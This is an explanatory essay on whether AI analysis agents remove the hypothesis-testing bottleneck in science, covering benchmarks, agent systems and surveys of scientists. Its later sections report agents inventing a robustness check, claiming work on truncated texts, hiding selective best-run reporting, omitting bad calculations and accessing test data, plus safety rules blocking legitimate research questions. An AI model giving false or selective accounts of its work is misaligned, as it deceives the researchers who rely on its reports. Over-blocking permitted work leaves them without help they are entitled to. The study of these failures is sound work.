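# Can AI data analysis remove the bottleneck of hypothesis testing in science, and what would that mean for collaboration?

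## What testing a hypothesis involves, and how AI is said to change it

A hypothesis test compares what a hypothesis predicts with data that could contradict it. Much of empirical science consists of such tests and the work around them, such as choosing a question, taking measurements, preparing the data and running the statistics. Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves, with software they had written or learned to use. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write and run the analysis code. Some scientists expect this to make testing easy and plentiful, and some expect easier testing to bring together data, methods and people that would otherwise have stayed separate. Others doubt that data analysis was the bottleneck.

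### From a question to a result

One example of a research question is whether neurons in a particular brain area respond to visual stimuli. It comes from *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in The Transmitter, an online magazine for neuroscientists.

The answer depends on what "respond" means. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a response could be more spikes after an image appears, fewer spikes, or the same number with different timing. The answer may also depend on the type of cell and on what the animal is doing. Philosophers call turning a loose idea into a precise one "explication". According to The Transmitter's essay, even "encoding" and "activity" have several definitions in neuroscience, and the choice among them can change the answer. Suppose the researcher decides to test whether a neuron fires a different number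 of spikes in the fifth of a second after an image appears than in the fifth of a second before.

The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing the animals, the images and the number of repetitions, and considering what else could produce the same pattern. A mouse may start to run when the screen lights up, and running might change the firing whatever the mouse sees, so the researcher should also record its movements. Careful researchers also preregister, which means they publish their planned analysis before they see the data.

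Then someone has to collect the data. For this question, that means surgically implanting electrodes in a living animal's brain and showing the animal the same images repeatedly.

The raw recording needs cleaning because an electrode picks up several neurons at once, along with noise. A procedure called spike sorting assigns each pulse to the neuron that probably produced it. Spike sorting traditionally took deep expertise in signal processing, according to The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code* (to vibe code is to describe a program in ordinary words and let an AI write it). If the sorting mistakenly merges two neurons, every later step treats them as a single cell.

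The analysis begins only at this point. Suppose the researcher shows an image 20 times, and the neuron fires more after it than before on 15 occasions and less on 5. The null hypothesis is that the image makes no difference, so "more" and "less" are equally likely, like heads and tails. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.04. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is not the probability that it is true, although people often read it that way.

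The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a neuron fires more after the image on 70% of presentations, the coin-toss test gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 42% of the time with 20 presentations, so the researcher will usually miss the response. With 100 presentations, the figure is about 98%. Design and data collection therefore determine most of a test's power before the analysis begins. An analyst can lose power by choosing a poor method, but can do little to make up for too few presentations.

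A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation of the difference, but vision may not be the right one either. The mouse may have been running, or the equipment may have clicked each time the image came on. A claim about "neurons in this area" also generalizes well beyond one neuron in one mouse. Researchers address these problems when they interpret the result. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2026) argues that an analytic output becomes a defensible claim only once someone has weighed the alternatives and limited the claim to what the evidence supports.

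The last part is validation, which means showing that a result holds outside the analysis that produced it, usually with new data or a new experiment. For example, another lab might record from the same area in other mice, or the researcher might block the signals from the eye and see whether the response disappears.

### Two kinds of test

A data-analysis agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the results and decides what to do next. Deciding the next step from the results distinguishes it from a chatbot that only writes a script. Given a recording and the question about visual responses, an agent would work out the file format, count the spikes around the time each image appeared and run a test. It would perhaps notice that one session's clock had drifted, correct for it and run the test again.

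How much time this saves depends on whether the recording exists. An existing-data test uses data already collected, often for another purpose, while a new-experiment test requires new measurements or an intervention. The question about visual responses could be tested either way. If a public archive holds recordings from the right brain area in animals that were looking at images, an agent can start cleaning and analyzing them immediately. The Transmitter's essay predicts that asking an agent to compute the answer this way will soon be easier than searching the literature for it. If nobody has recorded from that area, the researcher still has to perform surgery and record with electrodes.

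A case from November 2026 is an extreme example of the second kind. As reported in WATTBA's *AI-agent kiest gentherapie en voert herseninjectie uit bij levende muis* (2026), the American company Exin Therapeutics says that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 chose a gene therapy and a brain region by itself, and injected the therapy into a mouse with epilepsy. Models from OpenAI and xAI went through the same trial, and each made its own choice. When the story appeared, it was not yet known which therapy works, because that had to be measured in the animals.

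The difference between the two kinds of test matters because they can have different bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step that limits the rate of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps adds little. If a lab can run twelve recording experiments a year but has the staff to analyse only four, it finishes four. With an AI agent that could analyse a thousand, it would finish twelve, and recording would become the bottleneck. Tests on existing data don't have that limit, because the recordings have already been made. They are limited by how many good questions the lab's members can think of and how many answers they can check. Much of the dispute about AI and science arises because some people have the first situation in mind and others have the second.

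### The argument in five premises

The Transmitter's essay makes the optimistic case by analogy with cloth. Mass production gave people more fabric, good and bad, and nearly everyone ended up better dressed. On this view, AI will soon do the same for research by giving anyone who asks new analyses, figures and conclusions at low cost. There will be even more bad science than good, but if readers can find ways to tell them apart, both the quantity and the quality of science will be higher than ever.

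Spelled out, and with the hope about collaboration added, the argument looks like this:

1. AI makes competent data analysis cheap.
2. Analysis is what limits how many hypotheses get tested.
3. Existing data hold many answers that nobody has extracted, and the answers can be trusted.
4. Cheap analysis joins data, methods and people who would not otherwise have met.
5. Science as a whole therefore moves faster.

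The last claim is the conclusion, but it also needs testing, because it can be false even if the other four are true. Few people hold all five in their strongest form.

Premise 1 depends on the word "competent". The Transmitter's essay makes a strong claim for high-quality research at industrial scale, and reports that an agent from the International Brain Lab, a neuroscience consortium, already helps scientists reach unpublished conclusions in minutes. *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* (2026), also in The Transmitter and written by the head of a neuroscience lab, is more guarded. Members of that lab prototyped a complex decoding pipeline, software that reads information out of neural activity, within a day. But the lab head now spends far less time with the data and the code, and finds it harder to judge how much to trust a result. Poldrack accepts that agents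 can carry out analyses, but warns that they may also repeat familiar human failures, such as reporting only the analyses that worked or declaring success too early. If that happens often, agents make code easy to produce without doing the same for competent analysis. Analysis could still be the bottleneck, and the archives could still be full of answers, but agents wouldn't be the way to get at them.

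Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) challenges Premise 2 more than the other premises. The essay draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, and takes its terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. It says that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, but that refutations "remain physical and institutional" and so are still slow and expensive. Its opening story illustrates both points. At Imperial College London, a team under the microbiologist José Penadés spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass their resistance on. In 2024, before the team had published the result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's: some of these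 bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Google DeepMind remarks that the insight would have saved the team years, and it might well have. But Penadés could recognise the top answer as the right one only because the team had done the work to support it, and Co-Scientist had produced four other explanations in the same two days.

The essay allows for exceptions. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so conjecture and refutation can both proceed at computer speed. Automated laboratories may help elsewhere, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and don't make cells grow faster. For much of science, "the lab sets the pace", as Google DeepMind puts it. If that is right, premise 1 could be entirely true and the number of settled hypotheses would hardly change.

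The two essays agree more than this suggests. The Transmitter's is mostly about data that already exist, and it concedes that experiments on animal behaviour will need human hands until robotics improves, which it expects to take many years. Its history of the cloth trade also describes a bottleneck. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, decades before they took over weaving, and in between the hand-loom weavers prospered because yarn was cheap and demand for their work was high. The essay expects that experimental scientists may have a similar boom. Google DeepMind says that an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work could run in days, given secure access to the data.

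They also mean different things by "validation". In The Transmitter's essay, it mainly means confirming that the statistics support the conclusion in the text, which AI might come to do more rigorously than human reviewers. For Google DeepMind, it means testing an idea against reality, and most of that happens at a bench. So their real disagreement is about how many of their questions scientists can answer without going back to the bench.

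Premise 3 gives an optimistic answer that depends on two claims. The first is that existing datasets already contain the answers. The Transmitter's essay says that the large datasets released by the International Brain Lab and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, could be used to answer many more questions than they have been so far. The second is that the answers found this way are sound. The same essay is much less confident about this and calls reliability the biggest challenge, because thousands of AI agents analysing one open dataset will find many patterns that are there by chance. Either claim can be wrong on its own. The data may not fit together, and an article in The Transmitter's collection *AI in neuroscience* argues that AI can't solve the brain without data that do. It adds that the first large AI models of the brain exist because some areas of neuroscience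 had already done the slow work of making their data compatible. Even if the data fit together well, analysing them may produce many false positives. In either case, a lab would still benefit from quick analysis of its own new recordings.

Premise 4 is about people rather than data, and its backers say less about it than one might expect. The Transmitter's essay predicts that agents will combine tens or hundreds of datasets, which is impractical today because each new dataset takes a researcher so much effort to learn. Combining datasets doesn't necessarily bring researchers together. Google DeepMind comes closer to premise 4 when it suggests that agents could let scientists work across domains and bring new perspectives to old problems. But a scientist who can analyze another lab's recordings through an agent may never contact the lab. In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics'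 interview *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz describes how one person can now do projects that used to require large teams. This supports premise 1 but could undermine premise 4. Working alone in a new field also carries a risk. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) warns that newcomers may not know which questions to ask or which details to doubt. An agent will still run the analysis they request.

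Premise 5's most confident supporter is the economics writer Smith (2026), who argues in *A golden age of science is coming* that AI can do things human researchers can't do even in groups. The Transmitter's essay makes its own version of the premise conditional on readers being able to pick out the reliable and important results. That condition is serious because of what Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers can grow exponentially while progress stays flat or slows. If they are right about how science works, agents could analyse data well, remove a real bottleneck, extract sound answers from old recordings and introduce any number of strangers to one another, and science might still move no faster because nobody could absorb the results. Conversely, science could speed up even if premise 4 is false, through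 people working alone, or even if premise 2 is false, provided robots took over enough of the lab work.

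## How AI agents analyse scientific data, and how reliably

An agent given an unfamiliar dataset first opens the files and reads the metadata, the notes that explain what each column holds, its units, and how the experimenters collected the data. Then it writes a plan. To test whether neurons respond to images, for example, it might compare the spike counts before and after each image. It turns the plan into code, usually in Python, and runs it. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which rewrites the code and tries again. If the code runs, the model reads the output and assesses whether the answer makes sense, whether it needs another check, or whether the plan was wrong. When it finds nothing more to fix, it writes a report.

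Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, works this way. As Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* describes, a scientist can attach a file and ask in ordinary English for a meaningful hypothesis. Biomni picks tools, drafts a plan the scientist can read, and writes the Python to carry it out. The scientist can step in at any point. More than 10,000 labs already use a prototype, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

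*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where an agent finishes without an error but its output is wrong or incomplete. These failures are more worrying than crashes, which everyone notices. Suppose a neural recording gives spike times in seconds and image times in milliseconds, and the agent misses the difference. The code runs but finds no spikes near most of the images, so the agent reports that the neurons don't respond. An agent that inspects its results might catch the mistake, since a long run of zeros looks odd, but someone who reads only the final report may have no way of knowing. Good evidence about reliability therefore comes from people redoing the agent's work, or from testing the agent on questions with known answers.

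### AutoDiscovery and the measurement of surprise

Most agents start from a user's question, but AutoDiscovery, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, needs only a dataset and a description of it, and proposes its own hypotheses. It divides the work among several copies of a language model with different instructions (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AutoDiscovery*, 2025). One proposes an "experiment", meaning an analysis of the dataset's existing columns. Another predicts the result, and that prediction is the hypothesis. A third writes the code, an ordinary program runs it, and a fourth copy reads the output and sends the code back if it failed, for up to six attempts. A reviewer then compares the analysis with the plan, and if they don't match, the system may revise the plan once.

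A table with a few dozen columns supports an enormous number of hypotheses, so the system chooses among them by looking for results that change the model's belief in a hypothesis. Before the analysis, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true (the number used for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the main experiments). The answers vary, and the share that are "true" is used to measure the model's belief. After the analysis, the system shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.

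Write n for the number of times the system asks, k for the number of "true" answers before the results, and k′ for the number after. θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty about θ with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown quantity between 0 and 1:

Belief before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

Belief after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′))

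Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two:

Surprise = D_KL( P(θ | results) ‖ P(θ) )

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Even a fully expected result shifts the distribution a little, so the system counts only cases where the model's average belief crosses 0.5, or starts at exactly 0.5 and moves.

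Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 beforehand and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. Its average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which crosses the threshold, and the surprise is about 7.6. If it had answered "true" all 30 times afterwards, the average would have risen to 0.89, but the result would not have counted because its average belief already favoured "true".

The search itself uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. Each hypothesis is a point on a branching tree, and new hypotheses grow out of old ones: the model sees all the analyses along a branch and proposes the next. To decide where to grow, the program scores each point as follows:

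Score = (surprises in its branch ÷ visits to its branch) + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to its branch)

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours branches that the search has rarely explored, and the constant C sets the balance between them. After each analysis, the program updates the counts from that branch back to the root. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and came first on 17 of the datasets.

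These results shifted a language model's beliefs, but a scientist might find them obvious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked people to rate hypotheses from four datasets, with three raters for each hypothesis. The raters also found the hypotheses surprising 67% of the time when the search looked for shifts in the model's beliefs, compared with 11% when it looked for hypotheses the model labelled surprising.

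The 67% should be discounted somewhat, however. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they recruited them online and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field. The typical rater assessed twenty hypotheses in twenty minutes. Agreement was about the same among raters who knew the subject well (62%) and those who hardly knew it (64%), so the study shows that the findings surprise educated people, but not that they surprise specialists. Chance patterns can also surprise a model, so a search for surprising findings is likely to turn up flukes as well as real effects.

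Members of the research team checked 175 of the analyses, all from one dataset, and judged that about 98% were valid tests and about 98% followed the plan. They also warn that the model occasionally introduces variables that the dataset doesn't contain.

Each hypothesis took 75 seconds on average, though some took ten minutes. At the average rate, 500 in sequence would take a little over ten hours. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes a hosted version that typically runs for several hours and gives early users free credits, each covering one hypothesis. Researchers had used the hosted version to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May. A conventional program with no language model can be much faster. One written by Agarwal and colleagues tried standard statistics on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes, but it found mostly simple correlations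 and many near-duplicates.

In breast cancer data, the hosted system found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in another gene, TP53, less often than chance would predict. The model's average belief in this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and oncologists at the Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle found the pattern striking. (Under the published formula, a belief that starts at 0.50 can't rise above 0.75, so the hosted version presumably calculates it differently.) The 0.50 means only that the model's starting estimate favoured neither answer, and an oncologist might well have already had a view. Ai2 presents the pattern as a lead that needs validation, which seems right.

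### Kosmos and the check of its statements

Kosmos, a system from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a broad objective written by a scientist, and can run for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks in parallel, some for an agent that analyses data and some for an agent that reads papers. Summaries of the results go into a "world model", a structured record of the findings so far, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. Earlier agents tended to lose coherence on long jobs, and the shared record is meant to prevent that. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Its final reports cite a paper or a code notebook for every statement.

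To find out how many of the statements were true, the company gave expert scientists 102 of them from three reports. The scientists couldn't see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reach each result with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

| Type of statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
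| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All 102 statements | 79.4% |

The percentages are consistent only with small samples. The synthesis figure corresponds to 11 correct statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The company also built the system and chose the three reports, which it calls representative. Still, it makes sense that Kosmos is better at calculating something than at working out what it means. A discovery in a Kosmos report typically rests on 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of them would be wrong, and the report would not show which ones.

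In one of the company's own examples, Kosmos matched the human analysis but then drew a conclusion the data couldn't support. Researchers had found that cooling the brains of mice protected them from injury, and had measured hundreds of substances in the brain tissue to find out why. Kosmos got the measurements before the researchers had published their analysis. Like them, it found that the most affected process was the recycling of nucleotides, which are components of DNA and of the cell's energy carriers. Its estimates for the top 15 substances almost exactly matched theirs. But it also concluded that the cells were not making new nucleotides, even though the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it or using it up. Mitchener and colleagues point out this problem themselves.

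Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that a molecular geneticist at Stanford gave Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist corrected this, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before. This is a good result for the system, but it needed a correction from someone who knew what the column was for. A researcher who had downloaded the same file from an archive might not have known.

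Mitchener and colleagues also report that Kosmos could handle only about 5 gigabytes of data and did poorly with raw images and raw sequencing files. It worked best when people had already cleaned and labelled the data, so the lab still had to do work such as spike sorting. Repeating a run on the same data or rewording the objective could lead to different discoveries. Kosmos also tended to mistake statistical significance for scientific importance. Collaborators estimated that a run did about six months of their work, but an expert needed a lot of time to sort the valuable findings from the rest.

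### Questions with known answers

Having experts check an analysis is slow, and experts disagree. Scientists have spent years looking for genes that predict who will respond to the diabetes drug metformin, and studies with slightly different designs have given different answers. A benchmark that uses one team's conclusion as the correct answer may mark a reasonable analysis wrong.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test in which specialists gathered real biological datasets and wrote questions whose answers an experiment or a clinical test had already established. The questions include which gene the experimenters disabled in a set of samples, which virus had infected a patient (confirmed by a separate laboratory test), and which two samples come from the parents of a third. Each question writer also had to submit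 a worked notebook showing that the data contained the signal. The agent gets standard software, can install more, and can query public databases. Only its final answer is graded, so it may use any method.

Anthropic gave each of 99 questions to up to five human experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions that experts solved and 23.5% on the rest, where Claude Mythos Preview reached 30%. A typical expert working alone would also have missed some of the 76, since each needed only one expert to solve it, so the 77.4% should not be compared with a human score of 100%.

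Each model tried every question five times. Of the questions in the first group that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Among those the experts had failed to solve, that share fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. A scientist with a new problem runs an agent once and has no answer key. One run usually shows what the model can do on easy questions, but a correct answer to a hard question is often luck, so it would be worth checking whether several runs agree before believing it.

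Mythos Preview itself wrote this analysis of consistency. Anthropic's researchers thought it was sound but a little boring, because it refined the existing results without addressing a new question.

Opus 4.6 partly relied on memory. It sometimes recognised a sequence or molecular pattern that human experts had to look up, but in at least one case its prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer. Such knowledge probably helps less when the data contain something nobody has described yet. When the model was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on, an approach Anthropic also recommends to human scientists.

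Anthropic was testing its own models, but a benchmark built by Genentech and Roche gives similar results. CompBioBench consists of 100 computational biology tasks with single correct answers, and Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions. These scores date from April 2026, and newer models probably do better.

### When the report describes work that the agent didn't do

A benchmark that marks only final answers can't detect a false account of how the agent reached them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 real research tasks, describes an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that had to analyse two historical texts for claims about heredity and environment. The agent reported that, for a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue. It contained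 about twenty features, and the agent had simply assigned each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also reported coding both texts in full, although the downloads had broken off partway through.

The agent had analysed less material than it reported, used a cruder method than it described, and fabricated a check that made the result look solid. An AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code, and many human readers wouldn't compare them either.

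Other agents report their results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews several recent cases, including an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical versions of the same training job and submitted the best result for each dataset. They barely mentioned this selection, although their logs show that they were aware of it. When the evaluators removed the selection, little of the improvement remained. The review also cites evidence that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. If so, asking an agent whether it ran a check is less reliable than reading the code.

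An agent can also describe its work accurately but draw a conclusion that the work doesn't support. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analyses in which the evidence was sometimes too weak or flawed for the next step, so the agent should have stopped. Experts reviewed a sample of 60 cases from 11 agents without knowing which system had written each report. Where the agents should have stopped, they acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the reports (plausible range 31% to 61%). In about half of the failures the experts examined, the agent made a bad calculation but then left it out of the report or found an acceptable alternative.

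I would expect this weakness to matter more in science than ordinary coding mistakes do.

Conclusions that go slightly beyond the evidence usually read well, so they are harder to notice than coding errors, which often produce strange numbers.

### Agents under supervision

One remedy is to keep a scientist involved throughout the run. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that splits research into rounds. In each round, agents test one hypothesis on their own by searching the literature, writing code and criticising one another's results. Between rounds, the scientist looks at the evidence and picks, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. With Kosmos and AutoDiscovery, by contrast, the scientist's role is mostly to set up the run and read the results at the end.

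DiscoveryAgent also saves every step, so that a separate "audit agent" can trace a claim back to the code behind it and rerun that code. To test this, Queen and colleagues planted errors in the records. The audit agent scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Scientists who worked with an audit agent identified 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the audit agents also caught a natural one. While building a predictive model, DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test data, which would have made the model look better than it was. The researchers found the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the access and reran the work.

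Without a scientist's guidance, DiscoveryAgent did well on a task with a clear measure of success. It sorted variable stars into seven types from records of their changing brightness, with an average accuracy of 86.2% across the types. Kosmos reached 85.1%, a difference that chance could explain, and a model built on features designed by human experts reached 83.6%. Guidance mattered more for open questions. An economist used DiscoveryAgent to study home insurance in Florida, where premiums rose 83% between 2013 and 2023. The poorest quarter of households spent 6.6% of their income on insurance in 2023, up from 4.9% in 2018, while the richest quarter's share rose from 1.0% to 1.2%.

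Agents have a harder time when much of the knowledge they need is specific to one institution. European XFEL, a research facility near Hamburg, produces intense X-ray pulses that visiting scientists use to study matter, and some of its datasets run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Visitors often don't know the facility's software, and the instructions are scattered across manuals, code libraries and the memories of staff. In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) describe two assistants they built for these visitors. The first could consult only the documentation of one software library, and it wrote code that called functions incorrectly. The second could also search code repositories and test its work on the facility's computers.

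Thirteen staff members each tried the second assistant for an hour on a problem of their own. They liked its code and answers, especially when it cited its sources. But it kept testing code in its own isolated workspace, where it had no access to the real data, until the researchers forbade this. Even with written instructions, its behaviour varied with the model and the wording. Fuchs and colleagues recommend enforcing important rules in software. Their study collected impressions and didn't measure accuracy. They interviewed three visiting scientists beforehand, but only staff tried the assistants. The staff also said that visitors might need more human help than before, because they would bring in AI-written code that they couldn't fix.

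Three scientists who tried Claude Science, a research toolkit that Anthropic announced in June 2026, gave similarly mixed accounts in Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, said its suggestions for the next analysis often included his own top three and a couple he hadn't considered. Early testers had asked for a button that makes the system recheck its output sceptically, and Francis said it noticeably improved accuracy. He was less happy that safety rules blocked some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used the toolkit mainly for literature reviews, which were fast and well documented but contained occasional mistakes. He thought it still lacked a scientist's habit of doubting the data. All three planned to keep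 using it, but the sample is small and two of them had received early access from Anthropic.

### Which analyses still need an expert

Agents are most dependable when a person has settled the question, the data are clean, and a right answer can be recognised. Sorting stars meets these conditions, since the model can be scored on unseen data. So does copying numbers out of papers. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), agents conduct a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of how well people and AI work together. A second agent rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also made similar checks themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test. Routine comparisons between groups in a well-labelled table are probably dependable too, since Kosmos closely reproduced the human team's numbers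 on mouse brains.

Agents are less reliable on longer and less tidy tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 20% when they tried to replicate whole astrophysics papers. On questions about satellite observations of the Earth, agents were right 33% of the time, and their code failed 58% of the time. These figures are at least several months old, and models have improved quickly, so they are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of what today's agents can do.

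Some of the difficulty may remain even when the code is perfect, because many questions can be analysed in several defensible ways. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Someone has to choose the right comparison for the question and notice when the question can't be answered from the data. At present that should be a person who knows how the data were produced, like the geneticist who knew what the missing column meant.

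Premise 1 is therefore true of a large and growing class of analyses, but the price of running an analysis doesn't include the work of checking it. Checking Kosmos's analyses took specialists a long time. Audit agents may greatly reduce that work, at least for errors that show up in the code. They will help less when an analysis runs as planned but answers the wrong question.

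## Whether analysis or experiment holds research up

Good, cheap data analysis speeds up research only where there is a backlog of unanalysed data. Premise 2 is true only if such a backlog exists and is what limits how many hypotheses scientists test.

In a factory, work piles up in front of the slowest machine, and the machines after it stand idle for part of the day. The same can happen in a lab. If analysis is the bottleneck, unanalysed recordings pile up, and if recording is the bottleneck, planned experiments pile up.

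A backlog of ideas is harder to interpret than a backlog of recordings. Ideas take no effort to keep, and Google DeepMind remarks that most scientists have more than they can pursue. A long list of untested hypotheses is therefore weak evidence that testing holds research up. The evidence is stronger if the list has begun to grow faster, and the best evidence comes from speeding up one step and seeing whether the lab finishes more tests.

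### What 637 scientists reported

The most direct evidence on where backlogs form in research comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. The team, mostly from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined three data sources.

DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a study that started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's language model. Automatic filters removed private and educational use, kept the occupations that do most research, and then picked out the scientific work. This left about 360,000 interactions that probably concerned real research. Quantitative data analysis and modelling made up about 42% of scientific use, more than any other task.

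The second source was an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold. These models cover every broad field of science and mostly do different jobs from language models. A biologist might use Gemini to write a script and AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. Both speed up work at the computer, but the biologist still has to make the protein and see what it does.

In a survey, 637 scientists in the United States and Britain reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

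| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |

| Physical experiments and data collection are the main constraint | 24% |
| Checking AI output takes more than a tenth of the time saved* | 89% |
| Checking AI output takes more than a quarter of the time saved* | 46% |

*Of those who save time with AI.

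A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three quarters, so checking uses up a significant part of the time saved but usually leaves most of it. According to DeepTech深科技, the scientists put about a fifth of the saved time into running experiments and collecting data. That would be nearly an hour and a half a week, added to the almost eight hours that researchers in many fields already spend on such work. Faster analysis can therefore ease an experimental bottleneck a little if the lab is short of staff time, but not if it is waiting for a microscope or for cells to grow.

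Experiments and data collection were the most commonly named constraint, at 24%, but about three quarters of the scientists named something else. The backlog figure is also ambiguous, because an "untested" hypothesis might be waiting for surgery on a mouse or for someone to run a regression. Still, it would be odd if most of the growth were in hypotheses waiting for analysis, since the scientists who use Gemini get the most help with analysis.

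DeepTech深科技 illustrates the problem with an imaginary lab that thinks of 10 good candidates a month and can test 8. AI raises the ideas to 100 a month and the tests to 10, so output rises by a quarter and 90 candidates are left waiting instead of 2. Testing was already the bottleneck before AI, so the example doesn't show a bottleneck moving, as it is meant to. Many experimental labs may be in the same position, and in those labs premise 2 was false before anyone used an AI agent.

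### How far to trust the answers

A survey is a reasonable way to find out what kind of obstacle scientists face, because they know whether they spend their weeks waiting for equipment. It is less useful for measuring the size of the obstacle, since few scientists keep a dated list of their hypotheses, and respondents who say their backlog has grown over several years are relying on memory.

Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample may also overrepresent frequent AI users, because the team recruited through online panels. The survey does not show what would have happened without AI. A lab that lost a technician or a grant would also have a growing backlog.

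Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team also hadn't looked at how good the waiting hypotheses were, though he suspects that many deserve consideration. If he is wrong and most of them are plausible-sounding filler, the growing backlog doesn't show that a lack of testing is holding research up.

Google sells these tools, which is a reason for caution about the seven-hour figure. The finding on bottlenecks is less flattering to the product, but it fits the case Google DeepMind made two months earlier for public spending on laboratories.

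### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's own study gives a different picture of everyday use. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives the total as 580,186 messages, sent between 20 August and 22 September. Reading and acquiring knowledge accounted for 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 26.9%. Only 0.4% were requests for the AI to carry out a piece of research from start to finish, so these scientists still rarely used it for long unsupervised runs.

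Google, by contrast, found that data analysis ranked first. Part of the difference may come from how each study counted use. Google's sample includes requests that software sends to Gemini automatically, and one person's program can send a great many. Liao and colleagues calculated each scientist's mix of tasks and then averaged across scientists, so a heavy user counts no more than a light one. The companies also categorized tasks differently, and their products attract different people.

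On average, the scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests. A request counted as followed up if the scientist's next message about a scientific task in the same conversation, sent within seven days, asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. The rate was 38% for writing, 34% for research software and 34% for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more expertise.

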